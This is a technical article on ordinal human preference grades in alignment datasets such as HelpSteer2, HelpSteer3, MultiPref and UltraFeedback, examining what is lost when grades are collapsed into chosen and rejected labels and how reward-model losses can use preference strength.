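Selman and colleagues say that a failed assumption can produce false positives. Long and colleagues disagree, because if a treatment has no effect at all, both groups have the same distribution of grades, every odds ratio is 1 and the assumption holds. Their argument is sound for a simple comparison of two groups, but it doesn't extend to a model with other predictors, such as answer length, if those predictors violate the assumption and are related to the comparison of interest.

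The assumption matters more for describing a difference than for detecting one. Yet Selman and colleagues reviewed 144 trials with ordinal outcomes and found that in 60% of them, the researchers neither checked nor discussed the assumptions behind their analysis.

Long and colleagues recommend plotting the odds ratio at each cut-off, with its confidence interval, next to the common odds ratio. Formal tests of the assumption that the odds ratio is the same at every cut-off often lack the power to detect a violation. Uddin and colleagues found that the gap for survival was no smaller in trials that had tested the assumption and detected no violation. Using such a test to choose the main analysis can also raise the false positive rate. In a simulation by Long and colleagues, switching to a chi-squared test whenever the assumption seemed to fail raised it from 5% to 8%.

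An analyst who expects effects in both directions can plan to use a chi-squared test. The test can detect any kind of difference between two rating distributions, but it has less power when one model is better throughout. In the two-model example, it gives a p-value of about 0.00001, so the models clearly perform differently even though neither is clearly better overall.

Another option is a partial proportional-odds model, which gives some or all predictors a different odds ratio at each cut-off. Selman and colleagues warn that it can be less efficient because it estimates more parameters from the same data.

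If a developer has to choose between the models, Long and colleagues suggest assigning a value to each grade and comparing the average values. This is still averaging, but the developer decides how much each step between grades is worth. The values are partly subjective. Long and colleagues show that seven studies valued the grades of one stroke scale differently, so it makes sense to try several sets of values.

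## Which alignment datasets contain grades, and what happens to them?

Fitting an ordinal model requires the original grades, which some of the best-known alignment datasets don't include. Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Meta's data for Llama 2 are early collections of human preferences. UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 instead of human annotators. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has four human judgments of every pair. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use the scale from −3 to 3. Civil Comments is an older set of public comments that raters graded for toxicity.

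| Dataset | What raters were asked | What the developer released | What common recipes keep | Are the grades recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (2019) | How toxic a comment is, with four possible answers | Share of raters who called it toxic | Toxic or not, cut at 0.5 | Partly |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Which of two answers is better, and how strongly | Chosen and rejected texts | Chosen and rejected | No |
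| Llama 2 (2023) | Which answer is better, on four levels | No comparisons | Chosen and rejected, plus a margin (Meta only) | No |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 scored four answers from 1 to 5 on four properties | All scores | Best answer against a worse one | Yes |
| MultiPref (2024) | Which answer is better, clearly or slightly, or a tie | All four annotators' judgments | Majority choice | Yes |
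| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Five ratings from 0 to 4, and a preference from −3 to 3 | Combined grades, and individual ratings | Direction of the preference | Yes |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | A preference from −3 to 3 | Combined grade and up to three individual ones | Direction of the preference | Mostly |

### The older preference sets

Anthropic's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, but the HH-RLHF files contain only two texts per comparison, labeled "chosen" and "rejected". Researchers can sometimes infer preference strength from other signals. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) proposes using how quickly annotators answered or how much they agreed. HH-RLHF has neither response times nor several annotators per pair, so outsiders can't reconstruct its grades.

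Meta released the Llama 2 models but not the human preference comparisons used in training them. The four levels of preference in those comparisons are known only from Meta's paper and from the margins Meta used in training. Afsharrad and colleagues give one version of these margins as 3, 2, 1 and 0.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes HH-RLHF as part of a first generation of general-purpose preference data, with fairly weak models writing the answers and limited checks on the annotators. Later datasets tried to improve quality: the first HelpSteer gave its human annotators more training and longer guidelines, while UltraFeedback had GPT-4 do the scoring. UltraFeedback's scores are therefore not human judgments, though developers collapse them into good and bad labels in the same way.

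UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Hugging Face's widely used two-label version takes the answer with the highest overall score as "chosen" and picks one of the other three at random as "rejected". *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) instead pairs the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one.

Suppose the four answers score 9, 8, 7 and 3. The second recipe always produces a pair with a gap of 6, while the first is equally likely to produce a gap of 1, 2 or 6. The choice of recipe therefore determines how strong the preferences are. Each recipe keeps only one of the six possible pairs and gives it the same two labels, which don't record the gap. The Hugging Face version includes both answers' scores, so the gap can still be calculated.

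The gaze study used the same procedure for the Open Assistant data, which have an average of 2.82 answers per prompt. HelpSteer2 has only two answers per prompt, so there is no choice of which to pair. The researchers speculate that the resulting weaker contrasts are one reason their method helped least on HelpSteer2.

### How many pairs of each strength become "chosen"?

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) report that removing ties cut the HelpSteer2 training set from 8,677 comparisons to 6,766, a loss of 22%. HelpSteer3 went from 38,459 to 36,299, a loss of 5.6%.

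HelpSteer2 had already lost other pairs by then. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed 10% of them because even the three most similar judgments were more than two points apart. Judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are an example, since the closest three still span four points. Together, the two filters discard about 30% of the annotated pairs. These are the pairs that annotators found closest or disagreed about most, so the remaining preferences look clearer than the full set did. (The published agreement score, a weighted kappa, rises from 0.489 to 0.878 over the two steps.)

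Before removing ties, the team found a slight preference in 33.3% of pairs and a stronger one in 44.8%. The split between "better" and "much better" follows from the mean and standard deviation of the grades, 0.065 and 1.719. The average squared grade has to equal the variance plus the squared mean, or 2.96. If b is the share of "better" and m the share of "much better", then

b + m = 0.448 and 0.333 + 4b + 9m = 2.96,

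which gives b ≈ 0.28 and m ≈ 0.17. Across the training and validation sets, that works out as follows:

| Combined grade in HelpSteer2 | Share of pairs | Number of pairs | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 22% | 2,007 | Removed |
| Slightly better | 33% | about 3,040 | Chosen and rejected |
| Better | 28% | about 2,560 | Chosen and rejected |
| Much better | 17% | about 1,520 | Chosen and rejected |

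Slight preferences therefore make up 43% of the "chosen" labels, twice as many as "much better".

Slight preferences also account for 3.7 points of the 5.1-percentage-point lean toward the second response, which annotators preferred in 41.6% of pairs, compared with 36.5% for the first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favored whatever they read last. If reading order was the cause, collapsing the grades into two labels gives the judgments it affected most the same weight as the clearest ones.

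In HelpSteer3, preferences in the general, science and coding subsets peak near "better" in both directions, while the multilingual subset has a single peak near a tie, as HelpSteer2 does. The mean, standard deviation and number of ties limit the possible share of each grade across the whole set, but don't determine it exactly. If 15% of pairs are "much better", about 24% must be "slightly better" and 55% "better". If 20% are "much better", about 32% must be "slightly better" and 42% "better". Collapsing the grades gives about 9,800 slight preferences the same label as 6,100 "much better" ones in the first case, and about 13,100 the same label as 8,100 in the second.

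Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why HelpSteer3 has so few ties. The first is that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the three English subsets, may have trained them to give stronger verdicts. A different company handled the multilingual subset. But Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, where the grades cluster around a tie, so this explanation works only if Scale AI changed its training in between. The second is that HelpSteer2 and the multilingual subset both took prompts from an older collection, whose simpler requests may produce answers of similar quality. This doesn't fully fit either, since the coding prompts came from the same collection.

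Many rows in HelpSteer3 must be repeats, because Khorasani and colleagues' 36,299 untied comparisons cover 22,756 prompts, and 22,112 of those prompts have only one distinct pair of answers. In a separate check, the team removed duplicates and set aside a random tenth of the prompts, which contained 2,559 comparisons. That implies roughly 25,600 distinct comparisons among the 40,476 in the release.

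### What training code does with a tie

Some code keeps ties in the training data, but the model learns nothing from them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) prepares HelpSteer3 for DPO and uses only the sign of the combined grade. When the grade is 0, the code enters Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected answer, and logs a warning that the better response is unknown.

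The model always gives two identical texts the same score, so the loss for such a pair is −log σ(0), or about 0.69, and its gradient is zero. The pair takes up space in a training batch but doesn't change the model, so keeping it is nearly the same as deleting it.

If annotators find two different answers about equally good, a reward model should give them similar scores. An ordinal model can learn this from a middle grade. Deleting the tied pair, or copying one answer over the other, loses that evidence.

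### Ratings and comparisons give different labels

A developer can also build pairs from HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings by calling the higher-rated answer "chosen". The ratings and the preferences mostly agree, but about 27% of pairs have equal helpfulness ratings, and the developer would have to drop them. In 12% of all pairs, the ratings are equal but annotators consistently preferred one answer. In a further 7.4%, the ratings differ but the combined preference is a tie. About one pair in five would therefore be kept under one method and dropped under the other.

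Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that reward models trained on pairs built from ratings were disappointing in early experiments. Ratings are also more reliable for some attributes than for others. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator at 0.62 for helpfulness but only 0.26 for coherence.

The dataset card for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* includes an example in which the two methods disagree. The prompt asks for a JavaScript program that reverses the words in a sentence, reverses the letters in each word and then inserts each word's first letter between its other letters. Three annotators compared two responses and gave scores of −1, −3 and −2, which average −2, so Response 1 counted as "better".

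The same card shows written feedback on each program, starting with a phrase from a five-level scale that runs from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Three reviewers called the first program partially, slightly and mostly helpful. The second program got "partially helpful" in all three of its reviews. If the phrases are scored from 0 to 4, both programs average 2, but the first is labeled "chosen" in the comparison.

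The reviewers also disagreed about whether the first program worked. It inserts the first letter of the reversed word, which one reviewer called a mistake. Another considered the code fully correct because the prompt doesn't specify which word's first letter to insert.

### How a majority vote hides disagreement

Disagreements like that one are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been public only in combined form. They looked for pairs on which annotators preferred different answers, leaving out those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Such diverging preferences made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. (HelpSteer2's annotators had rated each answer separately, so the researchers counted a one-point difference as slight and anything larger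 as significant.)

They could apply this definition only because the data had grades. If two annotators find A slightly better and two find B slightly better, the answers are probably close. If all four feel strongly, whichever answer a developer picks, half of them will think it clearly worse. Both cases give a soft label of 0.5, so even a method that keeps the split between annotators can't distinguish them without the strength of each preference.

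To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. One disagreement can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
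| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer covers six considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer is a first-person description of the model as a robust server, and the other is a command prompt ready for input.

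Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports this for length and format. But about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disagreements involve errors, and some annotators may have missed a false statement in those cases. The researchers also based the categories on their own interpretation of the answers, since they didn't ask the annotators for their reasons. When three of the researchers independently labeled 50 new examples from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

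Majority voting hides disagreement among annotators and also exaggerates the preference a model learns. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote learns a reward gap of 0.41, because σ(0.41) = 0.6. If a developer instead collects three votes per pair and keeps only the majority label, A wins with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 65%. Over many similar pairs, the model learns a gap of 0.61. If 80% prefer A, majority voting raises the gap from 1.39 to 2.15.

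Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by training reward models based on Llama 3 8B, first on majority labels and then on every annotator's label. They recorded how sure each model was that its own preferred answer was better. These are the averages for 500 MultiPref test pairs and some of the groups within them:

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
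| Annotators agreed on a preference (127) | 79% | 67% |
| Most annotators reported a tie (141) | 66% | 58% |
| Diverging preferences (178) | 80% | 66% |
| Strong preferences on both sides (74) | 82% | 69% |
| All pairs (500) | 76% | 65% |

Training on every label made the model less confident, as the calculation predicts. But under both kinds of training, the model was about as confident on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed. It identified ties to some extent, and it was most confident when annotators had strong, opposite preferences. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority labels was slightly less confident on pairs that divided the annotators (72%) than on pairs where they agreed (75%).

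Keeping every vote therefore corrects a Bradley–Terry model's overall confidence but doesn't teach it which answers will divide people. The model gives each answer a single score, and a small gap between two scores can mean either that everyone finds the answers similar or that people disagree strongly. Zhang and colleagues' model, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer, was better at telling pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

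Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges also consistently pick a winner when people are divided. This penalizes a model for responding to an ambiguous prompt with a clarifying question, or for refusing a request that some users think it should refuse.

### Toxicity ratings

The ratings in Civil Comments were collapsed twice. For most comments, Jigsaw, a unit of Google, asked about ten people to choose "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". The main score it published is the share of raters who chose "very toxic" or "toxic". Its 2019 competition then counted a comment as toxic if that share was at least 0.5.

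If five of ten raters choose "very toxic" and five choose "not toxic", the comment scores 0.5. A comment that five raters call "toxic" and five mark "hard to say" also scores 0.5. Both count as toxic, even though raters disagree sharply about the first and half of them are unsure about the second. One changed vote would move either comment across the cut-off. Jigsaw later released individual raters' decisions, which lets researchers recover much of this detail.

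Many researchers still use the combined label. Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) criticize the standard practice of reducing judgments of subjective content to one majority label in *Learning Who Disagrees*. They argue that the disagreement reflects differences in annotators' identities and experiences.

### How recent work uses the grades

Several 2026 studies use these datasets, and they differ in how much of the grading they keep. Khorasani and colleagues use the combined strength from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 but not the individual annotators' scores. The gaze study reduces the grades to chosen and rejected. *Whose Gold?* uses all four judgments of each pair in MultiPref to measure disagreement between experts. *dedup filtered HS3*, a dataset derived from HelpSteer3, keeps both the combined and the individual grades and adds a written rubric to each pair.

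Three to five people judged each pair of answers in HelpSteer3, but NVIDIA kept only the three most similar judgments, as it had for HelpSteer2. If four people gave scores of 2, 2, 3 and −3, the release would include only the first three, and readers couldn't tell that someone had strongly preferred the other answer.

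## Is the discarded detail signal or noise?

Collapsing grades into good and bad labels loses little information if the difference between, say, a 3 and a 4 is mostly rater error. MacCallum and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to justify doing this must show either that the discarded detail is essentially error, which implies that the property being measured really has only two states, or that the detail is real but dropping it brings a benefit that outweighs the loss.

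There is a reasonable case for using only two labels. Annotators use scales in different ways and change their minds about how much they prefer an answer, and finer ratings often take longer to give. Some properties and decisions also have only two possible values. The final answer to a sum is right or wrong, and a developer either releases an output or blocks it.

### How noisy are the grades?

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts on Chinese painting score 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs, with ties allowed. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65. The share of scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%, although every expert could consult reference paintings for each score. (Some of this variation may come from the paintings, since each expert judged only one of three types.)

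The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. The researchers ranked the paintings separately for each expert, and Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.795 for the rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for those based on scores.

Preference strengths are unstable too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better", but only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The researchers therefore kept only the "much better" pairs.

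The 58.6% is somewhat further above chance than it would be if annotators had only two choices. They could also say that two answers were about the same, and a move from "slightly better" to a tie counted as a change. In the main data 18% of judgments were ties, so someone answering at random would have picked the same side about 41% of the time.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) puts the reliability of a single rater's preference ratings at 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, and calls both poor. Moderate reliability requires three or four raters per item, and good reliability multiplies the annotation cost by about nine.

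*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that annotators sometimes respond without having any underlying preference. If they have to choose, one answer is still labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A label of "slightly better" or "about the same" at least marks such a pair as doubtful.

### Does a cut remove the noise?

MacCallum and colleagues often heard researchers defend splitting scores into two groups by saying that a rough scale can't measure precisely but can be trusted to separate high from low. They tested this by simulating 10,000 ratings with a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variance reflected true differences. After a median split, the reliability was 0.51 when they compared the labels with the true values. It was 0.50 when they checked only whether each label matched the correct half of the true scale, which is all that those researchers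 claimed. Under a third definition, based on how often repeated measurements would give the same label, it was 0.60.

Cutting the scale into good and bad labels doesn't help, because a small error near the cut-off can reverse the label. It doesn't help when the original scale is less reliable either. With an initial reliability of 0.60, the three results were between 0.31 and 0.40.

Collapsing scores into two labels also doesn't remove differences in strictness between raters. If scores of 4 and 5 count as good, an expert who averages 2.30 will call far fewer paintings good than one who averages 3.65. Models with a term for rater severity, like the one in *Rating the Raters*, can correct for this even with two labels, but they can't detect from those labels that a rater avoids the ends of the scale.

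Comparisons largely avoid the problem of raters differing in strictness, because the same person judges both items. A scale from "much better" to "much worse" has the same advantage, so this is a good reason to ask for comparisons but not to prefer two labels over several. Personal habits can still affect even a coarse comparison. The painting experts' use of the tie option ranged from never to 26% of the time.

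Comparisons don't show whether either item is good, so Zhao and colleagues had to anchor the ranking to the 1-to-5 scale with paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Without these paintings, the average difference between two ways of calculating the final scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points.

### Asking a two-way question is different from cutting a grade

Much of the good evidence for two labels comes from questions that were asked in two-way form from the start. Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011), in *Quick, simple and reliable*, gave people the same survey questions more than once and found that forced yes-or-no answers were as reliable as answers on a scale with more categories. Respondents also answered faster in the yes-or-no format and found it less complex. Dolnicar and Leisch (2012), in *One legacy of Mazanec*, found that for evaluative beliefs, yes-or-no answers were more stable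 than answers on a seven-point scale and agreed better with a related measure.

These are market research questions, which are probably easier to answer than whether a long explanation is helpful. Studies closer to language models have found the opposite, though they are small. In pilots for the thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), annotators judged whether two sentences reported the same scientific finding. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.21 with yes-or-no labels and 0.45 with a five-point scale. Some versions of alpha give partial credit for near misses, which would favor the five-point scale.

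*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared formats for judging pairs of model outputs, with five annotators in each group. When annotators repeated some judgments a week later, self-agreement was 0.73 for the two-way format and 0.76 for a five-point scale. With so few annotators, this difference is weak evidence that people judge more consistently on the five-point scale.

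*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports experiments that randomly assigned crowdworkers either to give items numerical scores or to compare them, in seven tasks that included judgments of age, distance and relevance. Scoring took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long. Comparisons converted from the scores often contained more errors than comparisons that workers made directly.

An analyst who collects grades and then collapses them into good and bad labels may therefore ask raters a slower question and still get less accurate labels than a direct good-or-bad question would have given. Collapsing the grades can't restore the lost accuracy. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) cites the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that no estimate made from altered data can beat the best estimate from the original data. Collapsing the grades can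 improve on a poor analysis of them, but a better analysis of the full grades would do at least as well.

### When ratings contradict comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found what looks like a serious problem with human feedback. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. They then checked whether the higher-scoring answer was also the one that annotators chose:

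| Verdicts from scores and from comparisons | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasize that the formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs. But most of those disagreements involve a tie in one format, and outright reversals are much rarer.

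Two people who answer the same question also disagree a lot. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one of the two verdicts was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between people's ratings and comparisons is 63.1%. Changing the format therefore seems to produce about as much disagreement as changing the annotator.

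Some of the reversals probably have a better explanation than carelessness. In one example, two groups of annotators disagreed without either being obviously wrong. Those who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the answers separately penalized the denser one for not following the instructions.

The format in which people give judgments can affect which training method appears to work. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, then measured how much the picks improved on the original language model. When people compared the outputs with those of a reference model, a reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people scored the outputs, the improvements were about 4 and 5 points. Collapsing the ratings into good and bad labels wouldn't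 settle which result to believe, because people seem to value different things when they rate than when they compare.

### Does a strong preference predict agreement?

Separately from their work on training, Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are more likely than slight ones to match another annotator's choice. If strength labels were pure noise, both would be equally likely to match.

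They took the individual judgments of each pair and set one aside. If all the remaining annotators preferred the same response, they averaged the strengths of those preferences and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred that response too. They repeated this with each of the other annotators held out. For judgments of 1, 2 and 3, for example, holding out the 3 leaves an average strength of 1.5, and the held-out annotator agrees.

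| Average strength of the other judgments | Held-out judgments | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.98 to 4.32. The difference was similar, at 4.2 points, in a larger part of the data with 57,566 held-out judgments.

These percentages overstate how often annotators agree, because the test includes only cases in which the other two annotators gave the same judgment. Suppose the judgments are 1, 1 and −1. Holding out the −1 leaves two that agree, so the test counts one disagreement. Holding out either 1 leaves two that differ, so the test excludes those cases. It therefore counts a pair with one dissenter once and a unanimous pair three times. Working backwards from the totals, 118 of the 2,467 pairs had a dissenter,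 which is 4.8% of pairs but only 1.6% of the held-out judgments.

The audit also missed many dissenting judgments, because NVIDIA released only the three most similar judgments for each pair. If NVIDIA also removed pairs in which those judgments were more than two points apart, as it did for HelpSteer2, that filter would guarantee the two scores of 100%. When two judgments average more than 1.5, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3. A preference for the other response would be −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the pair would have been removed.

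Under that rule, the audit would show a gap even if strength were unrelated to reliability. Khorasani and colleagues conclude only that strength predicts agreement when the other annotators agree, and they don't treat strengths as evenly spaced or as calibrated levels of confidence.

Other evidence, which doesn't depend on NVIDIA's selection, supports the same conclusion. The three-day repeat test found a gap of about 15 points between strong and slight preferences, although with only 75 comparisons this could be chance (p ≈ 0.17). Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons contradicted each other more often when the two answers were closer in perceived quality. Strength labels probably carry information about how reproducible a preference is, but these studies don't show how much.

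### ResponseRank

Even if preference strengths carry information, a reward model has to be able to use it. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for strength signals that are noisy and hard to compare between people. One annotator may say "clearly better" where another would say "slightly better". The method therefore uses only the order of the strengths within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator.

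For each comparison, the reward model predicts a gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Suppose a group contains two comparisons, and the annotator expressed a stronger preference in the first. If the predicted gaps are s₁ and s₂, training tries to maximize

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

This is the probability of ranking the first comparison above the second, and both above an artificial comparison with a gap of zero. The artificial comparison contributes the 1 in each denominator and penalizes the model for preferring a rejected answer. With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the product is 0.46. If the model reverses the gaps, the product falls to 0.14. A Bradley–Terry model would assign these two choices a probability of 0.55 in both cases, because it doesn't use their relative strength. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(s), the Bradley–Terry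 model.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, using one randomly chosen annotator's preference for each pair, and repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data. They then measured performance on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models:

| What determined the order of strengths | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
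|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |

The gain from stated strength is not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Given the spread of the 30 runs, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 2. The test was also limited in how much benefit it could show, because MultiPref has only two levels of strength, slight and clear. A third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength from the same annotator, so they trained the model in the ordinary Bradley–Terry way.

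Most of the accuracy gain from stated strength on held-out MultiPref pairs appears to come from less overfitting. Stated strength raised accuracy from 70.9% to 73.9%, but a random order raised it to 72.2%, and training the Bradley–Terry model for two passes through the data instead of three gave 74.2%.

Agreement between annotators was the most useful signal, but it was also much more expensive. Kaufmann and colleagues counted a clear preference for an answer as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracted preferences for the other answer, and divided by four, the number of annotators. Two clear preferences for A, one slight preference for A and one tie give 2.5/4, or 0.625. The score combines four people's judgments and how strong they said their preferences were, while the Bradley–Terry model was trained on one person's choice.

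The 3.0-point gain shows that a good strength signal can improve a reward model, but not that ranking by strength is better than giving a Bradley–Terry model all four judgments. With agreement scores, the method matched the Bradley–Terry result using about 30% fewer pairs, but it used four judgments per pair, or 2.8 times as many judgments in total.

Response time would be an ideal signal of preference strength if it worked, because software can record it automatically. In theory, people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons by annotator and text length to account for differences in speed and reading time, but ordering them by response time still worked no better than a random order. They suspect the recorded times are misleading because MultiPref's annotators also had to judge other properties and justify their choices.

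In simulations with response times generated from known strengths, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. This shows that the method can use an informative signal, but not that real response times provide one. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which tried to predict individual evaluators' judgments, also found that data logged passively from the interface helped least. Recordings of people explaining their reasoning helped most but were by far the most expensive to collect.

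### Is a grade worth its price?

Keeping a grade that someone has already given takes almost no effort. An analyst who distrusts slight preferences can give them less weight or leave them out, but only if the grades were kept. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped slight preferences, which reduced its data from 673 pairs to 291, and it could identify the more reliable pairs only because annotators had graded them.

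Collecting a new grade takes time that could go toward more judgments. In the fuzzy-sets study, a five-point comparison took 52.8 seconds and a two-way one 45.2, so the same annotation time yields about 14% fewer graded judgments. Under the latent-quality model, a four-grade comparison of the closest pairs carries about 1.2 times as much information as a plain choice, so having fewer judgments would roughly cancel out the gain. For clear pairs, the extra information would easily outweigh the loss of judgments.

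That calculation assumes that stated strength reflects the same underlying quality as the choice and adds no noise. The weak ResponseRank result gives some reason to doubt this. The calculation also depends on the task, because asking for a grade should add proportionally less time when annotators spend most of their time reading. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), where reading the captions took up a substantial part of each judgment, eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing than at rating. The number of judgments can affect the total time more than the format does. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours on scores and 108 on comparisons, mainly because there were 12 times as many comparisons.

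A two-option question is better when the property has two states and the rater can check which one applies, as with the final answer to a sum. It's also better when the ratings will inform a yes-or-no decision that is already defined. A developer who wants to know whether a lawyer would send a letter as written should ask that directly, instead of collecting scores from 0 to 4 and guessing which ones mean yes. Two-option questions are also better for brief feedback from ordinary users, who are unlikely to learn a detailed scale.

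Graded judgments can be useful even when the final decision is binary. A developer must either show or block a possibly toxic output, but may want a stricter limit in a product for children. With graded judgments, the developer can move the cut-off without asking people to judge the outputs again.

MacCallum and colleagues also accept splitting a count into two categories when a large share of the sample has a count of zero. Their example is cigarettes smoked per day, where the zeros identify a real group of nonsmokers. Factual errors in model outputs could follow the same pattern, and "any errors" and "none" would then be sensible labels. The count would still be worth storing, because an answer with one wrong date and an answer with nine invented sources would get the same label.

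## How can a reward model learn from grades?

An ordinary reward model's loss ignores preference strength. It depends only on the gap s, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's:

plain Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ(s).

A developer has to change this loss to use the grade. The next training step widens a pair's gap, s, if the derivative of the loss with respect to s is negative, narrows it if the derivative is positive, and barely changes it if the derivative is near zero. For the plain loss, the derivative is −σ(−s). When the gap is 1, this is −0.27, whatever strength the annotator reported. The derivative never reaches zero, so the gap stops growing only if similar pairs carry the opposite label.

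### Margins, weights and soft labels

The Llama 2 researchers subtracted a margin m from the gap:

margin loss = −log σ(s − m).

With a margin of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the derivatives are −0.50 and −0.88. The loss pushes the scores apart more strongly for the clear preference, as it should. But for the slight preference, it also pushes almost twice as strongly as the plain loss did, which is odd because that label should produce a small gap.

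Margins also exaggerate the majority's preference when annotators disagree. Suppose three annotators in four slightly prefer answer A. A plain Bradley–Terry model learns a score gap s of 1.10, where σ(s) is 0.75. With a margin of 1 on every judgment, it learns a gap of about 1.78, which is what the plain model would learn if 86% of annotators preferred A.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues moved the strength outside the logarithm:

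scaled loss = −m · log σ(s).

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The derivatives are −0.81 and −0.27. The weights change where the gap settles only when judgments of the same pair conflict and differ in strength. If two annotators find A much better and one finds B slightly better, the weights are 6 to 1 and the gap settles at log 6, or 1.79, instead of log 2, or 0.69.

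Soft labels treat the grade as a probability p that the chosen answer is really the better one:

soft-label loss = −p · log σ(s) − (1 − p) · log σ(−s).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap s is σ(s) − p, where p is the target probability for the preferred response. Afsharrad and colleagues give p = 0.75 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one as example values. At s = 1, the derivative is then −0.02 for the slight preference and −0.22 for the strong one, so the strong preference widens the gap more. The derivative reaches zero at a gap of 1.10 for the slight preference and 2.94 for the strong one.

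In all three methods, the developer picks the numbers by hand. The data provide no basis for counting "much better" three times as much as "slightly better", or for treating it as 95%.

### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the boundaries between grades during training. They apply the ordered logit to the gap, so each grade corresponds to an interval between two thresholds. If a is the lower threshold for the annotator's grade and b is the upper one,

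ordinal loss = −log[σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)].

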